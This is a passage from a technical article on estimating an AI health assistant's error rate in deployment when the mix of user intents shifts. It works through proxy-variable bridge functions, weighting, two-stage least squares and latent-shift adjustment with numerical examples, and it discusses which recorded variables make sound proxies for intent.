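A function that isn't a bridge could satisfy this equation if it overestimated one group's error and underestimated another's by amounts that cancelled. The rank condition on W rules that out, because these amounts would have to cancel in several different mixtures of groups at once. If W carried no information about U, the mixture would be the same at every value of W. The constant function m = 0.102 would then solve the equation for the health assistant, although it is too high for people who are studying and too low for people making a decision. Averaging it over deployment would return the uncorrected error rate.

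L and X may depend on each other within a group, since the derivation uses only the group's average of L − m(X). The assumptions therefore allow the assistant to make more errors on messages with personal details, even among people with the same intent. But W must not help predict either the message or the error once intent is known. *Efficient estimation of average treatment effects with unmeasured confounding and proxies* (2025) describes independence conditions of this kind as "critical for identification but untestable", because they involve the unmeasured variable. They have to rest on knowledge of the subject and careful study design.

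### Which steps are published

Miao and colleagues published the argument that a solution to the equation in recorded variables is also correct within each hidden group. Iglesias-Alonso and colleagues proved the closest result for a change of population. They have full records from several source populations and only a proxy from the target population. Putting W in place of their source label and X in place of their proxy, and leaving out the treatment, turns their formula into

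error rate in Q = P(L = 1 | W) × P(X | W)⁻¹ × Q(X)

Here P(L = 1 | W) is the list of error rates at each value of W, P(X | W) is the table of input frequencies at each value of W, and Q(X) is the list of input frequencies in deployment. Their version uses a generalised inverse, so the table does not have to be square.

A source label affects the mix of hidden groups, while W is usually caused by the hidden factor. Tsai and colleagues point out in a similar case that reversing this causal arrow leaves the conditional independences unchanged, so the argument still holds. Alabdulmohsin and colleagues also use a proxy from the evaluation and only inputs from deployment, but they need a concept variable as well because they predict the label for each input. Averaging errors over all inputs is easier and doesn't require one. These papers estimate causal effects or adapt predictors, so the estimator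 for a model's average error comes from substituting into their arguments.

### The deployment error of the health assistant

Suppose the developer asked everyone in the evaluation whether they had a decision to make about their own care. Let W be 1 for yes and 0 for no. People misread the question or give careless answers, so 10% of those who are studying (A) say yes, as do 80% of those making a decision (B). Nobody asks the question in deployment. With 2,000 evaluation records, the expected counts are:

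| | W = 0 | W = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Records | 1,520 | 480 |
| Messages with personal details (X = 1) | 344 | 256 |
| Messages without (X = 0) | 1,176 | 224 |
| Errors | 108 | 96 |

The developer doesn't need to know the 10% or the 80%, or how many people have each intent. At each answer, the total of m over the messages has to equal the number of errors:

1,176 × m(0) + 344 × m(1) = 108

224 × m(0) + 256 × m(1) = 96

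The solution is m(0) = −0.024 and m(1) = 0.396. Half the deployment messages contain personal details, so the estimated error rate is

0.5 × (−0.024) + 0.5 × 0.396 = 0.186

This is the true deployment error. Weighting by personal details and the pharmacy signal gave only 0.159 because, unlike the bridge equation, it assumed that people with the same message and signal had the same mix of intents as in the evaluation.

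The hidden groups confirm that m is a bridge:

- A: 0.8 × (−0.024) + 0.2 × 0.396 = 0.06
- B: 0.3 × (−0.024) + 0.7 × 0.396 = 0.27

The value m(0) can be negative because it isn't the error rate on messages without personal details. Only the averages of m within the two groups have to be error rates. From A to B, the share of messages with personal details rises from 0.2 to 0.7 and the error rate rises from 0.06 to 0.27. A straight line through those two points reaches −0.024 at a share of 0 and 0.396 at a share of 1. Both values are extrapolations, because each group sends both kinds of message. Replacing −0.024 with zero would give an average error estimate of 0.198, which is too high.

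### Weighting the evaluation records by the proxy

The same estimate can also come from weights on the evaluation records. The developer chooses a weight r(w) for each value of W so that the weighted evaluation inputs match the deployment inputs:

Σ P(w, x) × r(w) = Q(x) for every x

The sum runs over the values of W. The estimated error rate is the average of r(W) × L over the evaluation. It equals the bridge estimate because

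E_P[r(W) × L] = E_P[r(W) × m(X)] = E_Q[m(X)]

L can be replaced with m(X) because the two have the same average at each value of W. The last step holds because the weighted inputs have the same distribution as the deployment inputs.

For the health assistant, the weighted records should contain 1,000 messages with personal details and 1,000 without:

344 × r(0) + 256 × r(1) = 1,000

1,176 × r(0) + 224 × r(1) = 1,000

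This gives weights of 0.143 for people who answered no and 3.71 for people who answered yes. The weighted error rate is

(108 × 0.143 + 96 × 3.71) / 2,000 = 0.186

Although the weights depend only on the answers, their averages within the hidden groups equal the weights that recorded intent would have given:

- A: 0.9 × 0.143 + 0.1 × 3.71 = 0.5
- B: 0.2 × 0.143 + 0.8 × 3.71 = 3

These weights differ from the ones that would give W its deployment distribution. If the developer asked the question in deployment, 52% of people would say yes, compared with 24% in the evaluation. Weighting the evaluation answers to match the deployment shares would give an error rate of only 0.138. In the evaluation, 67% of people who say yes are making a decision, but in deployment, 92% would be, and weights based on the answers' shares ignore that change. The weights from the matching equation are more extreme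 because they compensate for wrong answers to the question.

The weights can be negative. If people making a decision made up 80% of deployment, 60% of messages would contain personal details, and the weights would be −0.29 and 5.07. The estimate would still equal the true error rate, 0.228.

Cui and colleagues introduced the causal version of these weights. Ordinary causal weighting weights each treated patient by one over the chance of receiving the treatment, which requires knowing the confounder. They replaced this weight with a function of the treatment-side proxy, which *Identifying Interventional Joint Distributions via Extended Bridge Functions* (2026) calls a treatment bridge function. In *Inference on Strongly Identified Functionals of Weakly Identified Functions* (2022), Bennett, Kallus and colleagues proved for a broad class of problems that the bridge and weighting forms give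 the same answer. Their theorem covers the weights here if the target is an average of m(X) weighted by Q(x) / P(x).

Some corrections from the previous section follow from the same matching equation. If the hidden factor is the true label and the evaluation records it, then W is the label and the equation gives the label-shift correction. If W is the input, then r(x) = Q(x) / P(x), which is importance weighting. Alabdulmohsin and colleagues also consider cases where developers know the group during training but not in deployment, as can happen with sensitive demographic categories. W is then the group, and the weights are Q(u) / P(u).

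### A shortcut and its link to instrumental variables

With two kinds of message and a two-valued proxy, the whole calculation fits on one line. The covariance of two variables, Cov, is the average of their product minus the product of their averages. The equation for m makes it a straight line with slope Cov(W, L) / Cov(W, X), so the estimate is

error in P + [share with personal details in Q − share in P] × Cov(W, L) / Cov(W, X)

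= 0.102 + 0.2 × 0.02352 / 0.056

= 0.102 + 0.2 × 0.42 = 0.186

Weighting by the message uses the same formula with a slope of 0.13, the difference in error rate between evaluation messages with and without personal details. But the people change between evaluation and deployment, so the relevant slope is the one that compares groups of people. That slope is 0.42, the difference in error rate between groups B and A (0.21) divided by the difference in their shares of messages with personal details (0.5).

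Economists use the same ratio with instrumental variables. Suppose a researcher sends gym vouchers to a random half of a town. If the vouchers raise gym membership by 20 percentage points and lower average blood pressure by 1 unit, joining the gym lowers blood pressure by an average of 1 / 0.2 = 5 units among people who joined because of the voucher. The voucher is an instrument because it affects blood pressure only through membership. The ratio avoids the bias of comparing members with non-members, who differ in other ways.

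In the shortcut, W takes the place of the voucher and X the place of membership. Bennett and colleagues give instrumental-variable regression as an example of their general problem, and its defining equation has the same form as E_P[L − m(X) | W] = 0. But the slope has a different meaning here: W is related to the error through intent, so 0.42 isn't the effect of adding personal details to a message. That effect is 0.05 for people who are studying and 0.10 for people making a decision.

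Because the equations match, standard statistical software can do the calculation by two-stage least squares:

1. Fit a regression that predicts X from W in the evaluation records.
2. Fit a regression that predicts L from the predicted values of X. Its slope is 0.42 in the example.
3. Use the resulting line as m, and average it over the deployment inputs.

Tchetgen Tchetgen and colleagues call the causal version proximal two-stage least squares. They note that ordinary instrumental-variable software also gives confidence intervals that account for the uncertainty in the first regression. A developer estimating a deployment average still has to add the uncertainty from the deployment inputs.

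### Real messages and more than two hidden groups

A developer with real text can replace the yes-or-no X with a score s(x), such as a classifier's estimate of the chance that a message describes the writer's own situation. The bridge is then m(x) = a + b × s(x). If there are only two hidden groups, any score works as long as its average differs between them, because a and b can then be set to match two group averages. The score doesn't need to predict errors well, and one that separates the groups poorly makes the estimate noisier but doesn't bias it in large samples.

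With five intents, m has to match five error rates, so it needs at least four scores as well as the constant. W needs at least five values to check them. Tchetgen Tchetgen and colleagues give the general rule for categorical variables that each proxy must have at least as many categories as the hidden factor. Two yes-or-no questions have only four combinations of answers, so they can distinguish at most four groups.

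Miao and colleagues point out that part of the rank condition can be checked in the data. If X, W and U have the same number of values, an invertible table of input frequencies by W implies that both X and W distinguish all the hidden groups. If all three variables have two values, X and W only need to be correlated in the evaluation. In the example, 53% of people who answered yes gave personal details, compared with 23% of people who answered no. But this check relies on knowing how many values U has. If there were a third intent, X and W could still be correlated even though neither could distinguish all three groups.

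When m has more coefficients than W has values, many functions solve the equation. Tchetgen Tchetgen and colleagues note that all these solutions give the same causal effect if the conditions hold. The same reasoning applies to average error. Every solution has the right average in each hidden group, and therefore in deployment, even if the solutions disagree about individual messages.

Sampling error makes the choice between solutions harder. If X and W take many values, a small error in the measured error rates can produce a large change in m, a problem called ill-posedness. Tchetgen Tchetgen and colleagues avoid it by choosing a simple form for m with few coefficients. The solution is then stable, but the estimate can be biased if no function of that form is a bridge. Bennett and colleagues instead use flexible functions with a penalty on large values. They show that the final average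 has a reliable confidence interval, even though the data don't determine m, if the target of the average is smooth enough in a specific mathematical sense.

### Combining the two forms

A developer can also estimate both m and r, and use

average of m(X) over Q + average of r(W) × [L − m(X)] over P

This estimator resembles the doubly robust estimator of Guerdan and colleagues, but their weights and predictions use the same recorded variables, while here the weights use W and the predictions use X. For the health assistant, if m is set to 0.10 for every message, the first term is 0.10 and the proxy-weighted second term adds 0.086, so the estimate is 0.186 instead of the earlier 0.128. If the weights are wrongly set to 1 but m is correct, the first term is 0.186 and the second is zero.

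Cui and colleagues proved that the causal version is consistent (it approaches the true effect as the data grow) if the chosen form for either m or r is correct. In their 500 simulations of 2,000 records each, the bridge estimate and the weighting estimate each had little bias when only its own model was correct. According to Bennett and colleagues, the bias of the combined estimate depends on the product of the errors in the two parts, so two small errors leave a much smaller bias. *Nonparametric Instrumental Variable Inference with Many Weak Instruments* (2025) uses a similar correction and treats the two parts as a primal and a dual problem. Double robustness protects against a poor formula for m or r, but it doesn't help if W is related to the error within a hidden group, because both parts then rely on a false condition.

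### The standard error

Cui and colleagues also derived the influence function of the causal estimator, which measures how much each record moves the estimate. Applying it to separate evaluation and deployment samples gives

(standard error)² = average of r(W)² × [L − m(X)]² over P, divided by n

 + variance of m(X) over Q, divided by N

where n is the number of evaluation records and N the number of deployment inputs. For the health assistant, the two numerators are 0.565 and 0.044. With 2,000 evaluation records and very many deployment inputs, the standard error is √(0.565 / 2,000) = 0.017, and the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.153 to 0.219. Reducing the deployment sample to 2,000 inputs raises the standard error only from 0.0168 to 0.0175.

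| Estimate from 2,000 evaluation records | Average estimate | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| No correction | 0.102 | 0.007 |
| Weighted by personal details | 0.128 | 0.009 |
| Proxy recorded in evaluation | 0.186 | 0.017 |
| Intent recorded in both populations | 0.186 | 0.014 |

The proxy estimate is about twice as noisy as the message-weighted estimate, but with 2,000 records the message-weighted estimate's bias of 0.058 is far larger than either standard error. The same formulas suggest that weighting by the message would have a smaller typical error below about 120 evaluation records, despite its bias, though they are only approximate for so few records. Tchetgen Tchetgen and colleagues recommend the bootstrap for standard errors, which repeats the whole calculation on new samples drawn from the records with replacement. Here the developer would resample the deployment inputs as well.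 The interval accounts only for sampling error, and it widens quickly as the proxy weakens and Cov(W, X) approaches zero.

More than 99% of the variance from the evaluation data comes from the 480 people who answered yes, because their weight is 26 times as large as everyone else's. The estimate uses only the error rate and the frequency of each kind of message among people who gave each answer, so the developer can recruit people according to their answers without biasing it. Testing 1,000 people who answer yes and 1,000 who answer no would reduce the standard error from 0.017 to 0.012 with the same number of graded records.

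## Choosing proxies for user intent

In the worked example, the answers to the question about personal decisions met every condition by construction. With a real assistant, the developer has to judge from background knowledge whether each candidate proxy meets the conditions. Researchers usually justify their proxies this way, according to *Automating the Selection of Proxy Variables of Unmeasured Confounders* (2024).

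Checking a proxy involves looking for every route other than intent that connects it to the user's message or the model's error. For example, the product someone uses may also determine which tools the model has, which can affect its error whatever the user's intent.

### What counts as an intent

Studies of how people use assistants classify intent in very different ways. Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues (2025), in *How People Use ChatGPT*, sorted about 1.1 million messages by the kind of help the user wanted. Of these, 49% asked for information or advice, 40% asked the model to carry out a task, and 11% expressed something without asking for either. They also sorted messages into 24 topics and 332 work activities. Anthropic's *Economic Index June 2026 report* (2026) uses three purposes: work, coursework and personal. For health questions alone, Costa-Gomes and colleagues list 12 intents.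 *AI Persona, Service Consumption, and User Intent Entropy* (2026) merged 44 categories of chat into three intents, but six of the categories were too broad or mixed to fit a single intent.

For error estimation, U has to be fine enough that, within each of its values, the proxy carries no further information about the message or the error. Suppose some of the people making a decision have a chronic illness, which affects both what they write and how often the assistant makes an error. If the proxy is also related to illness, U has to include illness. Two intents and two states of health make four hidden groups, which in general require a proxy with four values and a bridge with three scores.

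Sometimes less is enough. Two groups can count as one if they have the same error rate and the same distribution of the message score. An extra group is also harmless if its averages lie on the same line as the others'. For example, some people ask on behalf of a child or another dependent, as Roy Chowdhury and Garimella found in 11% of Nigerian women's health conversations. Suppose 45% of such messages to the health assistant give personal details and the error rate for this group is 0.165. The average of the earlier bridge in this group is

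0.55 × (−0.024) + 0.45 × 0.396 = 0.165

The bridge therefore still works, however common these users are in deployment, and a yes-or-no proxy is still enough to find it.

Intent depends on the message more than on the person. Anthropic found that the share of Claude conversations that were personal rose from around 35% on weekdays to just under 50% at weekends. According to Anthropic's *Economic Index March 2026 report* (2026), coursework fell from 19% to 12% of conversations between November 2025 and February 2026, partly because of student holidays. An evaluation on weekdays in November could therefore have the wrong mix of intents for a weekend in February, even for the same product.

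### A purpose stated before the task

The most direct proxy is the user's answer to "What is this for?" The question should be about the task, because facts about the person can be a poor guide to it. Anthropic surveyed about 9,700 Claude users and linked their answers to their usage. Managers made up 23% of respondents, but management tasks accounted for 4% of sessions.

A stated purpose can still be linked to the message or the error in several ways:

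- **The question may change the message.** Someone who has just ticked "my own care" may leave that out of the prompt, or explain it more fully. A developer can check this by asking only a random half of the testers. With 1,000 people in each half and about 30% of messages giving personal details, a difference of more than about 4 percentage points would be hard to put down to chance.
- **The model may see the answer.** If the purpose goes into the model's context, it can change the output directly. The developer should store it separately.
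- **The grader may see the answer.** A student who ticks "my own care" by mistake would then have their answers graded as if they had a decision to make. Graders who need to know the user's circumstances should get them from another source, such as a later interview.
- **Hurried people may be careless in both places.** They may tick the wrong box and also write short, vague prompts that lead to more errors.

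The last problem is the hardest to fix. Asking the question again in different words would catch some careless answers, but removing the testers who gave them assumes that the remaining testers have the same error rates for each intent. Independence is most plausible when wrong answers come from ambiguous wording that confuses everyone equally.

Developers could avoid wrong answers by assigning each tester a purpose. But people pretending to have a decision to make may write differently from people who really have one, so behaviour within each hidden group may differ between testing and deployment.

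### The channel that brought in the testers

An evaluator might recruit people through a crowdwork site, a student mailing list and a patients' association. These groups probably use a health assistant for different reasons, so the recruitment channel is informative about intent, but the groups also differ in other ways.

In *How People Use ChatGPT*, Roy Chowdhury and Garimella (2026) analysed all the conversations in histories donated by people recruited through the crowdwork site Clickworker, not only those about health. Work made up 18.5% of conversations in their Indian sample, compared with the 27% Chatterji and colleagues reported worldwide. The participants were mainly gig workers and students, and their work conversations tended to be about CVs, job applications and messages to clients. Office workers would probably have brought different tasks. If U has only one value for work, the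 channel still helps predict the message within that value, so the channel and the message are not independent given U.

The channel is also related to the error through age if the patients' association has older members than the student list. In their health study, Roy Chowdhury and Garimella compared ratings of the same answers with and without the user's history. Adding the history was 1.46 times as likely to move a conversation into the high-risk band for users aged 36 and over as for those aged 18–25, after adjusting for intent and the original rating.

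The developer can fix this by doing the calculation separately for each age group, but the deployment logs must also include age. ChatGPT has this information for users who gave their age when they registered. If the testers also grade the answers, the developer should record which items they skip, because Guerdan and colleagues warn that crowdworkers may opt out of rating highly sensitive content.

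Channels work best as proxies for user intent when each attracts similar people for a different purpose. For example, a university could post one notice inviting students to try a revision aid and another inviting them to ask about their own health.

### Topics of earlier sessions

A user whose last ten sessions were about anatomy coursework is probably studying. An assistant that keeps session histories can use them as a proxy for intent without asking the user an extra question, and the user wrote those earlier messages before the current task began.

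Earlier sessions often contain facts that affect whether an answer is safe. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella had a language model grade 5,657 health conversations twice, once alone and once with a profile of what the user had already disclosed. In every country, the model graded about a quarter of the conversations low-risk alone but high-risk with the profile. For fitness questions, the high-risk share rose from 28–38% to 55–68%. Even if two people ask about fasting for the same reason, advice to fast can be harmless for one and dangerous for the other, who mentioned an ulcer a month ago.

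A coarse summary of the history reduces this problem. For instance, the developer could keep only the share of recent sessions about coursework and discard everything about health. If illness still affects that share, U has to include illness. Grading every answer without the user's history would weaken the link between the proxy and the error, but would also miss harm that depends on who is asking.

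Memory creates another route because an assistant may use earlier sessions in its answer. In the high-risk conversations that Roy Chowdhury and Garimella examined, ChatGPT used remembered information to adapt its tone and content but didn't add warnings or referrals. Turning memory off in the evaluation would close this route, but the developer would be testing a different system from the deployed one.

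Many users also have no useful history. Only 36% of the health conversations followed an earlier one that revealed something relevant about the user, and these were riskier than average even when graded on their own. In India, 29.3% of them were high-risk, compared with 21.5% of all health conversations. Dropping everyone without a history could therefore change the error rate within each intent, so it is better to treat "no history" as another value of the proxy.

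Users' histories also become outdated. In the study of general use, Roy Chowdhury and Garimella compared people's first three active months with their last three, typically 20 months apart. Among the same users, the share of conversations in which they mainly expressed themselves rose by 13.7 percentage points.

### Account type and product surface

The product someone uses can reveal a lot about their purpose. *AI in the Enterprise* (Counts, Chen and colleagues, 2026) estimates that 82–89% of chats with M365 Copilot, Microsoft's workplace assistant, are for work. But M365 Copilot has access to company files, emails and meeting transcripts, so its answers can differ from another assistant's even when two people ask the same thing for the same reason.

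Anthropic found a similar effect within its own products. It rated each conversation from 1 to 5 on how much it left to the model's judgement. Sessions in Claude Code, its coding tool, averaged 0.37 points higher than conversations in its chat and Cowork products. About two thirds of this gap came from people delegating more in Claude Code when they wanted the same kind of output. The median chat or Cowork conversation that produced a blog post or article took 13 rounds, while the median Claude Code session had a single human prompt. Opus, a more capable model than Sonnet, served 54% of Claude Code sessions and 10% of the others. Among conversations that used Sonnet, a gap of 0.26 points remained.

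A developer could send every tester's prompt to the same model with the same system prompt and tools. This would stop the product from affecting the error through the model's configuration, but the product would still affect how people write. The configuration also has to match the deployed one, or the estimate will be for a different system.

An account label that changes only the price is a better candidate. If students get a discount on an otherwise identical plan, the discount provides information about intent without changing the model. The discount is still related to age, so the calculation would have to account for age.

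Account age is probably a poor proxy for user intent. According to the news site PPC Land, Anthropic found that people who had used Claude for at least six months had more successful conversations than newer users, even after adjusting for task, model, country and use case. Experienced users may write better prompts, which would link account age to the model's error independently of intent.

### Country and language

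A user's country can be very informative about their intent. In the health data of Roy Chowdhury and Garimella, 49% of conversations in Nigeria were requests for general information, compared with 28% in Brazil. Emotional wellbeing accounted for 2% of conversations in Nigeria and 17% in Brazil. But country also affects the language of the prompt, and a model may make more errors in some languages than in others.

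The repair is to condition on language by solving a separate bridge equation for each language ℓ:

E_P[L − m(X, ℓ) | W = w, language = ℓ] = 0 for every country w

The developer then applies each deployment message's bridge and averages the results. This method compares people who write in the same language in different countries, such as English speakers in India and Nigeria. If all the Portuguese messages in the evaluation come from Brazil, W has only one value in that language, so it can't determine the bridge. The evaluation would also need Portuguese speakers from elsewhere, or a different proxy.

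Imperfect language detection would not fully remove the link. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella used a standard detector that often misidentifies Hindi and Urdu written in the Latin alphabet, so they recorded only whether each conversation was in English (or, for Brazil, in Portuguese).

Language is a poor proxy for user intent. In India, 89% of conversations that asked the model to do a task were in English, compared with 69% of those in which users expressed themselves. Most of this difference came from the topics discussed. Within the same topic, the median gap across the four countries was only 0.8 percentage points. Language is also part of the prompt, so it can't be independent of the whole input.

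Even within a language, country affects spelling, names and currencies. A coarse summary of the prompt can remove these links. If the bridge uses only a score for whether the message describes the writer's own situation, then within each hidden group W has to be unrelated only to that score and the error, not to every word of the prompt. A user's choice between "colour" and "color" is then harmless unless it affects the error.

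A coarse summary doesn't help if the user's country affects whether an answer is an error. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella point out that failing to refer someone to a doctor does the most harm where clinicians are hard to reach. If the definition of error includes this harm, the same answer can be acceptable in one country and an error in another.

### An intent label computed from the prompt

Usage studies often label intent by asking a language model to read the messages. A developer could do the same for every evaluation record and use the label as W. This takes little effort, but the label adds no information about the hidden factor.

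For the health assistant, the best such label is X itself, which records whether the message gives personal details. Of the 2,000 evaluation messages, 600 give details and 116 of those lead to errors. The other 1,400 lead to 88 errors. With W = X, the bridge equation becomes

1,400 × m(0) = 88

600 × m(1) = 116

so m(0) = 0.063 and m(1) = 0.193. These are just the error rates on the two kinds of message, so averaging m over deployment gives 0.128, the covariate-shift answer again. The label fails as a proxy because it is still related to the message once intent is fixed. Among people making a decision, 70% give personal details, and the label picks out exactly those people.

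Adding random noise to the label doesn't help. If W comes from the prompt alone, it gives no further information about the error once X is known, so

E_P[L | W = w] = Σ P(x | w) × P(L = 1 | x)

Because the sum runs over the inputs x, the function m(x) = P(L = 1 | x) always solves the bridge equation, and its deployment average is the covariate-shift estimate. If the label distinguishes the inputs well enough, m is the only solution. Otherwise, other solutions can give different deployment averages, and the data can't show which one is right. A better classifier doesn't change this, because its only input is still the prompt.

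Checks against human labels don't solve the problem either. In the health study, Roy Chowdhury and Garimella's classifier agreed with a human annotator on 82% of 100 messages, but the annotator was reading the same conversations. Chatterji and colleagues acknowledge that they "never directly observe the ground truth" for users' intentions. They gave their classifier up to ten earlier messages as context, which are part of X if the assistant also saw them.

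A label can be a useful proxy if it comes from separate text. In *Proximal Causal Inference with Text Data*, Chen, Bhattacharya and Keith (2024) wanted two proxies for an irregular heart rhythm missing from patients' structured records. They prove that two labels computed from the same clinical note remain related even when the condition is held fixed, because both depend on that note's wording. They recommend using separate documents, such as a nurse's notes and a heart-scan report, both written before treatment. In theory, one language model can read both, but in practice they needed two different models.

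For an assistant, the equivalent is to leave the current prompt as X and compute W from something the user wrote earlier, such as a free-text answer about why they signed up. The assistant must not see this text, because Chen and colleagues assume that their notes affect only the labels, and text in the assistant's context can also affect its answers.

### Feedback and follow-up messages

People sometimes reveal their purpose only after they get an answer. Someone may ask about the side effects of metformin and then write "so should I stop taking mine?" If a developer takes W from such messages, or from thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, W can depend on whether the answer was right, and so be related to the error even among people with the same intent. Conditioning on language or age doesn't remove this link. If feedback identified every error perfectly, W would equal L and the estimator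 would return the label-shift answer, 0.77.

Feedback is also sparse. *Reading Between the Lines* (Nam, Salawa and Chandra, 2025) studied 372 developers using a coding assistant at Google. The developers rated only 0.6% of about 36,000 turns, in about 2% of conversations. Sentiment in their next messages gave a positive or negative signal for about 8% of turns. This signal matched human labels 75% of the time on a balanced sample, but it measured satisfaction, and a user may be satisfied with a wrong answer. The method can't assess conversations with only one user message, which were about a third of the total.

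Users who rate answers are not a random sample. *From Metrics to Meaning*, by Zhao, Patterson and colleagues, studied an Amazon chatbot over two months. Users rated 270 of its 8,029 answers (3.4%), and about 85% of the ratings were negative. After an update to the chatbot, the ratings alone suggested that satisfaction had risen by 0.164. An estimate based on six automatic quality scores, for a larger sample that included unrated answers, suggested that it had fallen by 0.059. The model behind the second estimate was trained on the same sparse ratings, so it isn't reliable either. But the disagreement shows that self-selection could change even the direction of a result.

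Feedback also varies widely between products. Nam and colleagues found about seven negative turns for every positive one, while Chatterji and colleagues found more than four good interactions for every bad one in ChatGPT by July 2025. Both used language models to read users' next messages. Negative feedback may also reflect an unclear prompt or a refusal, and *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (2025) examines both possibilities.

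Asking users about their purpose before they see the answer avoids this problem. Feedback may still be useful as a noisy measure of error, but using it that way requires different assumptions from using it as a proxy for intent.

### What to record in an evaluation

For most assistants, a purpose stated before the task is the best starting point, because the developer controls when to ask and who sees the answer. An evaluation for the health assistant could collect the following:

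1. **At recruitment:** the channel, and the tester's age, country and language, in the same categories as the deployment logs. The developer should also record who declines to take part.
2. **Before the prompt:** the purpose of this particular task, whether it concerns the tester or someone else, and the time of the answer. Usage studies can suggest the options, such as coursework, general interest, a new symptom or an existing condition.
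3. **When the model runs:** the model version, system prompt, tools and any memory in its context. These should match deployment.
4. **At grading:** the error, any items that graders skipped, and exactly what the graders knew about the user.

A second proxy from a separate source, such as the recruitment channel, is also worth recording because it makes some of the assumptions testable.

The developer should choose the prompt summary and the number of purposes before looking at the errors. A longer list of purposes can distinguish more hidden groups but leaves fewer records for each purpose. If 5% of 2,000 testers choose a purpose, it has only 100 records, and an error rate of 0.20 would give about 20 errors. Recruiting more testers who choose that purpose would help, as long as they resemble the earlier ones.

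## Recovering hidden groups to estimate error on each kind of input

The developer can't tell which answers to check from an average error rate of 0.186. Suppose a clinician reviews every answer that has more than a 25% chance of being wrong. In the evaluation, the health assistant made errors on 19% of messages with personal details, so the clinician would review none of them. In deployment, it makes errors on 27% of these messages, which make up half the traffic, so the clinician should review them all. To find this out, the developer needs the chance of error for each kind of message in deployment.

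Write Q(Y | x) for the chance of each true label given the input x in deployment. If the model's output on x is f(x), then

chance of error on x = 1 − Q(Y = f(x) | x)

Averaging this over the deployment inputs gives the model's error rate. If the true label doesn't depend on the model, the same probabilities also give the error of any other model on the task. For open-ended advice, Y is the error L, so Q(L = 1 | x) is the probability of an error on x, but only for the model whose answers the grader marked.

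### The adjustment formula

Alabdulmohsin and colleagues showed how to calculate Q(Y | x) when the evaluation records contain the input X, the label Y, a proxy W and a concept C, while the deployment logs contain only X. Their central formula is

Q(Y | x) ∝ Σ P(Y | x, u) × P(u | x) × Q(u) / P(u)

The sum is over the hidden groups u, and ∝ means that the developer scales the results so that the label probabilities add up to 1.

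The formula follows from latent shift. Within a group, the distribution of inputs and the chance of each label given the input are the same in both populations. By Bayes' rule, a group's share of the people who send input x in deployment is therefore proportional to P(x | u) × Q(u), and so to P(u | x) × Q(u) / P(u).

None of the three factors is directly available, because nobody recorded U. Two conditional independences make it possible to recover them:

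- Within each hidden group, W is unrelated to X, C and Y.
- Among people with the same U and C, Y is unrelated to X and W.

X and W must also meet the rank condition, and the label must be more common in some groups than in others at the value of C that the developer uses.

For the health assistant, let Y be the error and let C be 1 if the message asks for a recommendation and 0 if it asks for facts. These invented numbers reproduce the error rates from the original example:

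| | A: studying | B: personal decision |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of asking for a recommendation, without personal details | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| Chance of asking for a recommendation, with personal details | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Chance of error on a request for facts | 0.04 | 0.15 |
| Chance of error on a request for a recommendation | 0.14 | 0.40 |

For instance, the error rate for people who are studying and give personal details is 0.4 × 0.04 + 0.6 × 0.14 = 0.10, as before. Personal details now affect the error only by making a request for a recommendation more likely.

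### The six steps

The proxy W is again the answer to the question about having a personal decision to make. The developer doesn't know that 10% of group A and 80% of group B say yes.

**1. Form two matrices.** The developer takes the evaluation messages that ask for a recommendation and calculates these shares:

| Share of requests for a recommendation | Everyone | People who answered yes |
|---|---|---|
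| All messages | 1 | 0.3625 |
| With personal details | 0.7031 | 0.3000 |
| Wrong answer | 0.2375 | 0.1288 |
| Wrong answer, with personal details | 0.1838 | 0.1103 |

The top two rows form the matrix F and the bottom two form G. Because C has the same value throughout, personal details, the answer to the question and the error are unrelated to one another within each group. Each entry of F is therefore a sum over the groups of simple products. The matching entry of G is the same sum with each group's term multiplied by that group's error rate. In matrix form,

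F = RᵀMS and G = RᵀMΛS

R contains the share of each group that gives personal details, and M contains the size of each group. Λ contains the error rates, and S has one row for each group, written (1, share of the group that answers yes).

**2. Take eigenvectors.** Everything except S and Λ cancels in the product F⁻¹G = S⁻¹ΛS. For the assistant, its rows are (0.103, −0.030) and (0.371, 0.437). An eigenvector is a vector that a matrix only stretches or shrinks, and the eigenvalue is the factor by which it does so. Here,

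(1, 0.1) × F⁻¹G = 0.14 × (1, 0.1)

(1, 0.8) × F⁻¹G = 0.40 × (1, 0.8)

The eigenvectors show that 10% of one group and 80% of the other answer yes. The eigenvalues are the two groups' error rates on requests for a recommendation.

**3. Inverting the mixture gives the groups behind each input.** Of the people who gave personal details, 43% answered yes. Since 10% of one group and 80% of the other answer yes, 47% of these people must be in the second group. Of those who gave no details, 16% answered yes, so 9% are in the second group.

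**4. Solve for the change in each group's size.** Let r(A) and r(B) be Q(u) / P(u) for the two groups. Messages with personal details rose from 30% to 50% of the total, and the others fell from 70% to 50%, so

0.533 × r(A) + 0.467 × r(B) = 0.5 / 0.3

0.914 × r(A) + 0.086 × r(B) = 0.5 / 0.7

The solution is 0.5 and 3. This is the label-shift correction of Lipton and colleagues, with the hidden group in place of the label.

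**5. Find the error within each group.** Among people who gave personal details, the assistant's error rate was 13.3% for those who answered no and 27.5% for those who answered yes. Group B makes up 16.3% of those who answered no and 87.5% of those who answered yes. These figures give two equations, and solving them gives error rates of 10% for group A and 30% for group B. For messages without details, the same calculation gives 5% and 20%.

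**6. Combine.** For messages with personal details, the formula's terms are 0.10 × 0.533 × 0.5 = 0.027 and 0.30 × 0.467 × 3 = 0.420. Their sum divided by 1.667, the total for right and wrong answers together, is 0.268. For messages without personal details, the result is 0.104. The deployment messages are split evenly between the two kinds, so the average is 0.186, the same as the one-proxy estimate.

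Only steps 4 and 6 use the deployment logs. If the mix of users changes again, the developer can repeat those two steps without a new evaluation.

The eigenvectors come in no particular order, and the mathematics doesn't show which group is studying. Alabdulmohsin and colleagues sort the groups by eigenvalue, but the order doesn't affect the result because the formula sums over the groups. The number of groups matters more. They suggest assuming as many groups as W has values, or reducing the number of values if there are fewer groups.

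### Why the proof needs a concept

Without the concept, the evaluation records of messages, answers and errors would be equally consistent with nobody having misread the question. The groups would then be the 24% of people who said yes, with an error rate of 0.20, and the 76% who said no, with an error rate of 0.071, whereas the true groups have error rates of 0.27 and 0.06.

The concept rules this account out. Of the people who said yes and asked for a recommendation, 83% gave personal details, but the figure is 86% among those who also received a wrong answer. If everyone who said yes belonged to one group, giving personal details would be unrelated to the error among these people, and the two percentages would be equal. The gap is small, however. With 2,000 evaluation records, only about 66 of these people would have received a wrong answer, so the sampling error on the 86% would be about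 4 percentage points.

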